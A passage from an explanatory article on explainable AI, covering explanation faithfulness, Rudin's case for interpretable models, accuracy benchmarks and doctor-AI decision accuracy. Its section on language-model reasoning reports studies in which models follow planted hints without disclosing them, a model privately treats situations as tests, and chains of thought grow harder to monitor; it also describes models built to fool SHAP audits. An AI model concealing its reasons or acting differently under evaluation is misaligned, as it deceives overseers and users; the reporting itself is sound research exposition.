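With black patches, the heatmaps did little or no better than a random ranking. A scan full of black squares is unlike anything in the training data, so the squares may have lowered the model's confidence wherever they were placed. When the researchers left the patches out of the computation, all three methods clearly beat the random ranking, and two did much better than HiResCAM. In the malignant case the researchers show, every method designed to explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion, so a doctor could not have picked out the more faithful methods by eye.

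The model was right for only 57% of test scans, and Poolpol and colleagues do not know whether the ranking of methods would hold for stronger models. The ranking of methods may also depend on the test used. In *qZACH-ViT*, maps from a variant of Gradient Attention Rollout were almost unchanged after randomisation when measured by the overall similarity score, but the ranking of patches did change.

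A developer can also deliberately defeat an explanation method. *TRACE* cites a demonstration in which models made biased predictions while their SHAP explanations looked harmless. SHAP usually runs the model on made-up combinations of inputs, so a developer can build a model that gives fair predictions on those combinations but biased ones on real people's data. An auditor who suspects bias therefore needs to test the model's decisions directly.

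### Explanations that disagree

Two methods can give different explanations of the same output. In work first released in 2022, Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a blank case to the real one. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* reports that the methods frequently contradicted each other on four real-world datasets.

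Two methods can contradict each other without either being wrong. *GRANITE* (2026) traces such contradictions to differences in how methods treat interactions between inputs and how they treat inputs that tend to occur together. Suppose a model uses a patient's oxygen level but not their breathing rate. One version of SHAP gives the breathing rate no credit, because changing it would not change the output. Another gives it some credit, because a fast breathing rate makes a low oxygen level more likely. The first version shows which inputs the model uses, while the second shows how knowing the breathing rate helps predict the model's output. A doctor who sees only a bar labelled "breathing rate" cannot tell which version produced it.

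*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that researchers who publish attributions also report at least one randomisation check, a measure of faithfulness, a measure of stability and the known weaknesses that apply. These details would help a hospital choose software but would be of little use to a doctor during a consultation.

Explanations also vary between equally accurate models. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the correlation between SHAP's rankings of the inputs was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order. In one illustration, two models rate a defendant high-risk, but the main reason given is prior convictions for one model and age for the other.

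Models of the same type mostly agreed. The large differences were between types, such as decision trees and linear models. A linear model cannot represent an interaction like the one between findings A and B, so it has to reach the same yes-or-no answer in another way. Thackshanaramana argues that more data will not remove this difference when the outcome depends on interactions. But more data does seem to help in general. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) found on five datasets that the SHAP explanations of similarly accurate models were highly variable with fewer than 128 cases and gradually converged as the amount of data grew.

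Each explanation in the defendant's case could be faithful to its own model. The two models may well work differently, but *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that differing attributions are not conclusive evidence of this. To challenge the score, the defendant needs the explanation of the model that the court used. Neither explanation establishes why people reoffend. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, the group of models about as accurate as the best one.

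### Rudin's case against partial fidelity

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations should not be used to justify high-stakes decisions. She mainly criticizes explanations that are simpler models built to imitate a black box. If such an explanation matched the black box everywhere, the black box would be unnecessary, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases are wrong cannot trust the explanation or the model.

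In the earlier pneumonia example, 100 of the 1,000 patients had lung scars. A set of simple rules might match the model for all 900 patients without scars and for none of the 100 with them. The rules would then agree with the model for 90% of patients but misstate it for the 100 patients whose ratings most needed checking.

As a partial remedy, the software can run both the rules and the black box on each patient and withhold the explanation whenever their outputs differ. Users would then know which 10% of cases had no valid explanation.

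Rudin's stronger argument is that an explanation may reach the same output as the model for different reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS scores with a linear model that used race, among other factors, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model can approximate the scores by using race even if COMPAS never does. Even perfect agreement on every defendant would not show that COMPAS uses race. She suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

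Her argument has less force against explanations that do not try to imitate the whole model. The statement that a patient's risk would fall from 40% to 15% if finding A were absent is exactly true of the model in the example. It is incomplete, and a doctor could misread it, but it can be simpler than the model without being wrong. The same is true of Shapley values when the software computes them exactly.

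Explanations that are only partly faithful to the model can also be good enough for developers looking for faults, a use that Ghassemi and colleagues accept. If one heatmap in ten is wrong, the developer loses some time on false leads but can test each suspicion by changing the images or retraining the model. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant usually cannot run such a test, so an approximate explanation is a poor justification for the decision.

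### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. A user can ask for an explanation after the answer, or have the model write out its reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. These steps can help the model reach the right answer, but they may not accurately describe how it did so. *Explainability of Large Language Models* concludes that simply asking a current model to explain itself cannot ensure a faithful explanation.

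Two early tests, both from 2023, showed that a model's stated reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or put errors in them, and that the answer often stayed the same. Turpin and colleagues put biased hints into prompts, and the models followed the hints without mentioning them in their reasoning.

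More recent tests on medical questions have found similar failures. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models had to list up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and ran the model again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

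This does not prove that the other 90% were invented. If a fever, a cough and a shadow on the lung all point to pneumonia, removing the fever doesn't change the diagnosis, even though the fever was a good reason for it. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound. They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, which they interpret as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. But each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly when passages were missing.

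Their experiment with hints is more convincing. When the researchers added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, which is not very surprising for models trained to follow instructions. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. Adding only the hint changed most of the answers, yet a doctor reading the explanations would usually have seen no sign of it.

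Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar removal test on six mostly smaller models with 150 questions. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. One model cited both the facial features and the heart defect as reasons for its answer, but only removing the heart defect changed the answer. Across all the models, 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed.

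The figure was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and then add plausible reasons. A simpler possibility is that when a model's confidence in an answer is low, the answer may change after almost any edit to the question, or even when the same question is repeated. The concepts cited for these answers would then look more influential than they were. Consistent with this, the figure was also higher for questions on which a model's answers varied over repeated runs.

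Chains of thought are sometimes faithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that they tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to do the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test in which three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were substantially more faithful than other models, though the test used only one kind of hint. A doctor cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just because it is coherent. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model can give complete and correct reasoning that did not cause its answer, so researchers have to test faithfulness by changing something and observing the result.

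Newer models may need the written steps less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the faithfulness of written reasoning depends on the model needing to write it down, improvements in solving problems without it could make written explanations less informative.

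### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Some have hoped to explain a network completely by breaking it into understandable parts and working out how those parts produce its behaviour. This was long the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey writes in his December 2026 update that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

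Translating activations into text has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. One turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding them accurately. When the researchers examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers corroborated such findings with independent methods.

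The researchers acknowledge that nothing in this training explicitly rewards faithful descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* compares this with chain of thought, where people judged the written steps by whether they led to right answers. In both cases, text can help produce the desired result without accurately reporting what happened inside the model. Lindsey describes text readouts as tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

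Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding networks directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in very large models. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an older image model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design. Cammarata presents the claim as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, a doctor would still need to know how thousands of these neurons combined to produce one patient's rating.

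## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

A doctor usually cannot tell whether a post-hoc explanation matches the model it describes. An interpretable model avoids this problem because the explanation is the calculation itself. Many developers still build black boxes, mainly because they expect them to make fewer mistakes. The size of any accuracy loss from using an interpretable model instead depends on the kind of data and on which interpretable model is compared with which black box.

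### Models a person can follow

Point scores are much older than machine learning. Rudin traces them back to at least 1928, when a model of parole violation gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Software can now choose the points from data. In one model, which an algorithm called RiskSLIM produced, a person leaving prison gets one point for two or more prior arrests, one for being aged 18 to 24 and minus one for being 40 or over. Other details of the arrest record can add up to two more points. The total score s gives the risk of another arrest within three years:

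risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − s))

Someone released at 22 with two prior arrests and no other relevant factors has a score of 2, which means a risk of 73.1%. Someone with the same record released at 45 has a score of 0 and a risk of 26.9%. A judge could check either figure by hand and would see what the score leaves out, such as whether the person has a job.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that fits the case gives the answer. Like a decision tree, it is readable only while it is small, so developers can have the software minimise this sum:

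share of training cases the model gets wrong + λ × number of rules or end branches

If λ is 0.01, the software adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one error per 100 cases. Older algorithms built trees one branch at a time without reconsidering earlier choices. Rudin says these trees might use 200 conditions where five would have been as accurate. Newer algorithms search for the best small model, which is much harder to compute.

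Rules and points make risk jump at a threshold, whereas in reality it often rises gradually, or is high at both ends of a scale, as with body temperature. A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each input its own curve and adds up the values. As Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) recount in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, later versions also added terms for pairs of inputs. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a well-known model of this type. Its prediction has the form:

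g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which is the probability of "yes" when the outcome is yes-or-no. β₀ is a starting value, fᵢ is the curve for input i, and fᵢⱼ is the joint effect of inputs i and j beyond their separate curves. The function g sets the scale on which the contributions add up. For probabilities it is usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 100%.

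The earlier example with findings A and B shows what the pairwise term is for. The risk was 10% with neither finding, 20% with A, 15% with B and 40% with both. If g leaves percentages unchanged, then β₀ is 10, the term for A is 10, the term for B is 5 and the pairwise term is 15. The Shapley chart divided those 15 points between A and B, but the additive model displays them separately. A doctor who learns that finding A was a laboratory error can subtract 10 and 15 from 40 to get 15%, the correct risk with B alone.

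The EBM software builds its curves from many very small decision trees. For each input in turn, it fits a tree to the remaining errors using only that input, then adds a fraction of the tree to the input's curve. After many rounds, it adds terms for the pairs of inputs that most improve the predictions. It doesn't include every pair because 30 inputs form 435 pairs, too many graphs for a person to read.

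### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues on predicting deaths from pneumonia gives the best-known example of what a readable model can reveal. In the 1990s, researchers had trained several kinds of model on hospital records to estimate which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-learning program learned from the same records that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

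The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than patients without asthma. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept these patients alive. The researchers decided not to use the neural network, because it had probably learned the same pattern and they could not see what else it had learned.

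Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with pairwise terms on pneumonia records. It was about as accurate as the black-box models they compared it with, and its graph for asthma showed a negative contribution to predicted risk. Any doctor who saw the graph would know something was wrong, and a developer could correct the model by changing that one term.

An accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so the pattern made the model's predictions more accurate. Correcting it would probably lower the measured accuracy slightly while making the model much safer. Leaving asthma out of the training data might not work, because a flexible model could learn the same pattern from other inputs, such as an inhaler prescription.

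The example also depended on a pattern that doctors knew to be absurd. Doctors could miss a wrong curve that looked reasonable. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a method for building additive models out of readable rules, warns that the rules may reflect bias, measurement artefacts or sampling patterns, and that users should not treat them as causal or diagnostic thresholds unless experts have validated them.

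### DARPA's chart and Rudin's reply

There is a simple mathematical argument for a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. The set of all decision trees includes the small ones, so the best tree overall must fit the training data at least as well as the best small tree. The same holds for any other restriction on a model's form. With unlimited data, a restriction could only reduce accuracy or leave it unchanged.

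With limited data, however, a flexible model can also fit chance patterns in the training records that will not recur in new patients. Restricting the model prevents some of this overfitting and may remove more error than it adds. The mathematics therefore does not settle which model will be more accurate on new cases.

In 2016, DARPA illustrated the supposed trade-off with a chart in its call for proposals. The chart plotted types of model by learning performance and explainability, showing deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable, and decision trees as the reverse. Rudin objects that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no scale. She adds that producing such a chart from a real experiment might require comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018.

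She argues that the accuracy gap is often negligible for structured data, meaning tables in which each column is meaningful by itself, such as age or number of prior arrests. Once developers have prepared the columns well, logistic regression and short rule lists often perform about as well as neural networks and large collections of decision trees.

She also argues that readable models help developers improve the data. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by 1% at most. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. Its most accurate models were sparse. Developers who use black boxes can clean data too, so we can't tell from one project how much of the improvement came from readability. But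 the asthma case suggests how a readable model might help developers find what needs correcting.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and colleagues accept that making a model smaller almost always reduces its accuracy somewhat, particularly when the model is extremely small. But they deny that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which they define as whatever constraints help people understand a model in a given field. This definition is so broad that their claim is difficult to disprove. For example, it covers both a list of three rules, which a judge could memorise, and a model with 30 curves, which a judge would need an afternoon to study.

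Researchers can draw the curve from data if they choose a definite measure of readability. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) did so for several tasks, including predicting high-ozone days from 72 inputs. It scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-ozone day above a randomly chosen normal one. A model with one input scored 0.802, and the best model on the curve scored 0.878 with about five inputs and almost no interactions between them. There was a trade-off, but a model could score close to one tuned only for performance without using most of the 72 inputs.

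### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's most striking example is a rule list for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. An algorithm called CORELS produced it from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
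4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares such rule lists with COMPAS, the commercial risk score, on data ProPublica had collected. The rule lists were right for 66.5% of defendants on average and COMPAS for 66.0%, a difference well within the variation between test samples.

COMPAS can require more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. Staff have far fewer chances to make a mistake with a rule list that needs only age, sex and number of prior offences, and a defendant can check all three.

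The comparison has limits, however. The researchers counted every COMPAS score of 5 or more, on a scale of 1 to 10, as a prediction of arrest, which discards any difference between a 5 and a 10. COMPAS is also not a machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Her example is therefore good evidence that courts gained no accuracy from a secret formula, but weaker evidence about neural networks. She does cite other studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending no better than interpretable ones.

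Both models are wrong about roughly one defendant in three, and both wrongly predict arrest much more often for Black defendants than for white ones. With the rule list, anyone can see that age and prior offences produce this disparity, but that does not make the predictions fair.

### Why a simple model may exist

Many models of very different kinds often reach nearly the same accuracy on the same data. The Rashomon set contains all the models in a class that come close to the best one:

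R = {f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

L(f) is the expected error of model f on new cases, f* is the best model in the class, and ε is the margin. If the best model is wrong in 27% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong in at most 28% of cases.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, show how similar the results can be, using loan data with 23 inputs from the American credit-scoring company FICO. The company had released the data for a competition to explain black boxes, and the organisers did not expect interpretable models to be accurate enough. These are five of the seven models in the comparison, with the variation across ten test samples:

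| Model | Loans predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 69.7% ± 1.7 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% ± 2.2 |
| Boosted trees (each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones) | 72.3% ± 2.4 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% ± 2.3 |
| Interpretable two-layer additive model | 73.8% ± 2.0 |

A single tree with seven end branches also reached about 72%. But the models used the data quite differently. Scrambling one input, an outside estimate of the applicant's risk, raised the boosted trees' loss by 18% and the additive model's by only 1%.

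A large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Models can be placed on a map so that those making similar predictions lie close together. Suppose that every complex model on this map has a simple one within a distance δ. This is often a reasonable assumption, since a shallow tree can approximate a deeper one, particularly if the deeper tree was not fitting noise in the data. Any circle of radius δ then contains at least one simple model, so if 50 such circles fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, the set contains at least 50 simple models. A larger set has room for more circles.

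Noisy outcomes make the set larger. Whether someone is arrested again may depend on whether they find work next month, which no court record contains. Suppose chance events like this reverse the outcome for a random 20% of people. A model with a 10% error rate would then have a 26% error rate, and one with a 15% error rate would have a 29% error rate. The gap between them shrinks from five points to three, so a margin of three points now includes the weaker model. In general, if chance reverses a share ρ of outcomes, every gap is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ.

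*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how noise also leads analysts to choose simpler models. Noise makes results on a training sample less dependable, so complex models do well in training but less well on new cases, and analysts who notice this switch to a simpler class. On 19 datasets, the researchers found that simpler classes contained a larger proportion of good models. This could help explain why so many successful examples of simple models come from criminal justice, lending and medicine, where outcomes are hard to predict.

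None of these results guarantees a simple model for a particular hospital. The map argument works only if every complex model has a simple neighbour, and a complex model may have none when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together. Semenova and her co-authors say they illustrate the steps from noise to simplicity in natural settings but do not prove them for every case. A mathematically simple model might also make little sense to a doctor. Because L(f) is an average, two models in the set can be wrong about different patients. The simple one could be less accurate for patients with lung scars and more accurate for others.

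A simple model can exist and still be difficult to find. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) note that finding the best small model can be NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. They suggest running several standard methods first, which takes little computation. If those methods all perform about equally well, a search for an accurate simple model is more likely to succeed.

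### What happens on tables of data

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives, five of them black boxes, using 20 datasets and 68,500 runs. It concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data. This means that accuracy need not fall as models become easier to interpret, but an additive model can still be less accurate than an alternative on a particular dataset.

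A larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers with results on 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more inputs, though their advantage had narrowed over time. But for years the strongest black-box models on tabular data were boosted trees, so matching neural networks does not show that interpretable models match the best black boxes.

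Older claims that simple models predict nearly as well as complex ones can sound more reassuring than they are. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Suppose predictive power means the reduction in errors compared with always giving the more common answer. In the earlier example, 480 of the 1,000 patients had pneumonia, so always answering "no pneumonia" would be wrong 480 times. The model was wrong 120 times, which is 360 fewer errors. A simple model with 90% of that reduction would make 324 fewer errors, or 156 in total, so 36 more patients would get a wrong rating.

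The choice of interpretable model also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, January 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, nine for predicting quantities and seven for sorting cases into two groups, with some methods counted in both. For quantities, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were clearly ahead. For sorting cases, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics were little help in predicting which would do best. The study did not test these methods against black boxes, so it cannot show whether interpretable models are less accurate. It does show that a developer who gives up after trying one interpretable method may have missed a better one.

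On some datasets the gap is obvious. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compared several models on seven tasks, including XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree model. The scores below are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the cases in each category and raises fewer false alarms. Rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Task | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
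|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Departing customers | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Type of forest | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Phase of a gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| Rating of a car | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |

A hospital could hardly accept a drop from 0.942 to 0.476. But a decision tree recovers most of the loss on the forest and car tasks, so logistic regression understates how well interpretable models can do there. The gesture task is stronger evidence of an accuracy gap, because XGBoost does far better than both the decision tree and logistic regression. The comparison doesn't include an EBM, which might have done better. Large trees are also much harder to read than small ones.

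The three tasks with the widest gaps all have more than two possible answers. The inputs for the car task are also all categories, and developers may need to turn each category into a separate yes-or-no input before logistic regression works well. Rudin and colleagues assume this has been done when they say that logistic regression is often hard to beat.

Results on carefully chosen data are less favourable to linear models than Rudin's account suggests. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept only the 51 that were distinct, realistic tasks of suitable size and quality. They rated models by Elo, the chess rating system, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated side wins. The tuned linear models scored 919 and LightGBM, another boosted-tree method, scored 1,532, a gap that implies LightGBM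 would beat the linear models in about 97% of comparisons.

However, an Elo score reflects how often a model wins, not by how much. A model that is better by a tenth of a point on every dataset would have a very high rating. TabArena therefore also reports "improvability", which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than the given model's. If a linear model is wrong in 20% of cases and the best model in 18%, the linear model's improvability is 10%. A hospital would need a figure like improvability, or better still the number of additional patients the linear model would get wrong.

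Additive models with pairwise terms do much better than linear ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested their version on a benchmark of 300 datasets, where it ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at sorting cases into categories, close to the leading boosted trees. But it uses every pair of inputs, so with 30 inputs it would have 30 curves and 435 surfaces. Some of its accuracy may come from having so many terms, which also makes it hard to read.

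Dimitriadis and colleagues also removed whole regions of data from training and tested the models on those regions, much as a hospital might start receiving a new kind of patient. Their additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets. The average difference was 0.247 on R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, but most of that came from two datasets, and the typical difference was about half as large. The researchers also excluded datasets on which both models failed. The result still matters to hospitals, because the model that is more accurate on familiar patients may not be more accurate on unfamiliar ones.

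### Images, free text and pretrained models

Unlike a column in a table of patient data, a single pixel in a chest X-ray means little on its own, so a model that fits a separate curve for each pixel would be useless for detecting pneumonia. Free text has a similar problem. The word "pneumonia" in a doctor's note is evidence for the disease unless the words before it are "no sign of", and a model that adds up separate words will miss the negation. Neural networks do well on such data because they construct their own features from combinations of pixels or words.

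Developers can build a readable step into the network. A concept-based network first estimates named findings, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart, and a simple formula then turns them into a diagnosis. A doctor can check each finding against the X-ray and correct any that are wrong. With text, a language model could extract the findings from a patient's notes and pass them to an additive model. In both cases people can inspect the formula, but the step that produces the findings is still a black box.

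A prototype network compares parts of an image with parts of images from its training data. Rudin describes one that identifies birds. It matches the head, throat and feathers of a new bird with those of a clay-coloured sparrow in its training images, then adds up the weighted similarities. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from.

Rudin and colleagues conclude in a 2021 survey that interpretable networks can be as accurate as black boxes, even on difficult image tasks. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, partly because some of the researchers developed the methods they cite. Matching the network an interpretable model was built from is also easier than matching the best model available, and image models have improved a great deal since then.

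Prototypes can reveal some serious faults. Rudin mentions a pneumonia network studied by Zech and colleagues, who found that it was using the word "portable" on X-rays, a label for the type of machine. If a prototype network relied on that label, the label would probably appear among its prototypes. A comparison between two patches of lung would be much less informative. The network might have matched them by texture, brightness or scanner, and the doctor would have to guess which, just as with a heatmap.

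Pretrained models have now widened the gap on tables too. Developers train a tabular foundation model on a very large number of datasets, many of them artificial. A hospital can then give it a table of past patients with known outcomes, and it predicts the outcome for a new patient without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists recent TabArena scores of 1,957 for the foundation model Kumo-Tabular and 1,410 for LightGBM, which implies that Kumo-Tabular should win about 96% of comparisons between the two. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that the newest models of this type win about 83% of comparisons on another benchmark. Interpretable models that had nearly caught up with boosted trees therefore have a stronger competitor.

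Several groups have tried to make the new models easier to inspect. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the final layer so that every prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes:

ŷ(x) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if past patient i had pneumonia and 0 otherwise, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. If three past patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the first two had pneumonia, the predicted chance of pneumonia is 80%. The method, KernelICL, performed about as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A doctor could look up the patients with the largest weights.

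The final average is perfectly faithful, but the weights come from a network that nobody can follow. If the network relied mainly on age to judge which patients are similar, like the flawed model in the Michigan experiment, a doctor with an 84-year-old patient would see the records of other elderly people, most of whom had pneumonia. The doctor might find the comparison convincing, but the average would not show that the patients' lungs had hardly affected which records were chosen.

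*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes TICL³, a method that gives each patient a linear formula, so the doctor can see how much each input adds to the result. TICL³ fits one formula to the whole dataset, uses a foundation model to find similar past patients, and fits a correction using those patients. Across 386 tests, it was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, in 266.

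Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the doctor cannot see how the inputs affected the choice of similar patients or the numbers in the formula. The formula also changes from patient to patient. Caruana's team could examine one graph for asthma and fix it for everyone, but a developer using TICL³ might find a sensible effect for asthma in the shared formula and not know that the correction reverses it for some patients.

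Elhadri and colleagues' method, XNNTab, has a related weakness. It came close to XGBoost on most of the seven tasks, with 0.634 against 0.638 for gestures, and its last step is a simple weighted sum. But a neural network learns the features in that sum, and the software describes them afterwards with rules. For one feature in the income data, the rule fitted only 24% of the training cases that strongly activated the feature. On the forest task, predictions used 115 features on average. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and not always complete, so the problem of faithfulness still arises when the rules describe the features.

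### What one point of accuracy costs

Suppose a hospital uses a model to rate 10,000 patients a year and can choose between a black box that is right for 90% of them and an interpretable model that is right for 89%. The interpretable model would give 100 more wrong ratings a year, or about two a week. In a national service with four million patients, the same gap would lead to 40,000 more wrong ratings.

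A wrong rating harms a patient only if the doctor follows it. If doctors catch 30% of the errors of either model, they will follow 700 wrong ratings from the black box and 770 from the interpretable model, so the lost point costs 70 wrong decisions. If they catch more errors when they can follow the model's reasoning, the difference can disappear:

| | Black box | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
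| Wrong ratings per 10,000 patients | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Wrong ratings that doctors catch | 300 (30%) | 400 (36%) |
| Wrong ratings that doctors follow | 700 | 700 |

The doctors would have to catch about 36% of errors instead of 30%. With a gap of five points, the interpretable model would give 1,500 wrong ratings, and the doctors would have to catch 53% of them. They could therefore make up for a small loss of accuracy fairly easily, but not a large one. Experiments would have to test whether interpretable models help people catch errors at all.

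The calculation also assumes that doctors do not reject more of the correct ratings, of which the interpretable model gives 8,900. If seeing its reasoning led doctors to reject another 1% of these and decide wrongly, they would make 89 more wrong decisions, which would nearly cancel the benefit of catching 100 more errors.

A hospital may not be able to tell whether choosing the interpretable model loses a percentage point of accuracy. If a model is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy in a test on 1,000 patients typically varies by about one point in either direction by chance, so the less accurate model could easily score higher. The hospital would need several thousand patients to measure the difference reliably, and more to find out whether the additional errors are concentrated in one group, such as patients with lung scars.

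Developers often don't build an interpretable model to compare with their black box, so they can't report the difference in accuracy. Rudin has proposed that organisations introducing a black box for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A hospital could then see whether the difference was half a percentage point or ten before deciding whether interpretability was worth the lost accuracy.

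## When a person and an AI together decide better than either alone

When a doctor uses AI advice, the accuracy of their decisions depends on how accurate the AI is, how much of its wrong advice the doctor catches, and how much of its correct advice the doctor rejects.

### The accuracy of the pair

Suppose an AI advises a doctor on whether a patient has pneumonia, yes or no. Let q be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its right advice that the doctor follows, and o the share of its wrong advice that the doctor overrides. With only two options, overriding wrong advice always gives the right answer, so:

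accuracy of the pair = q × c + (1 − q) × o

The AI alone would be right in a share q of cases. The pair therefore beats it only if:

(1 − q) × o > q × (1 − c)

The left side is the share of all cases in which the doctor corrects the AI, and the right side is the share in which the doctor rejects correct advice.

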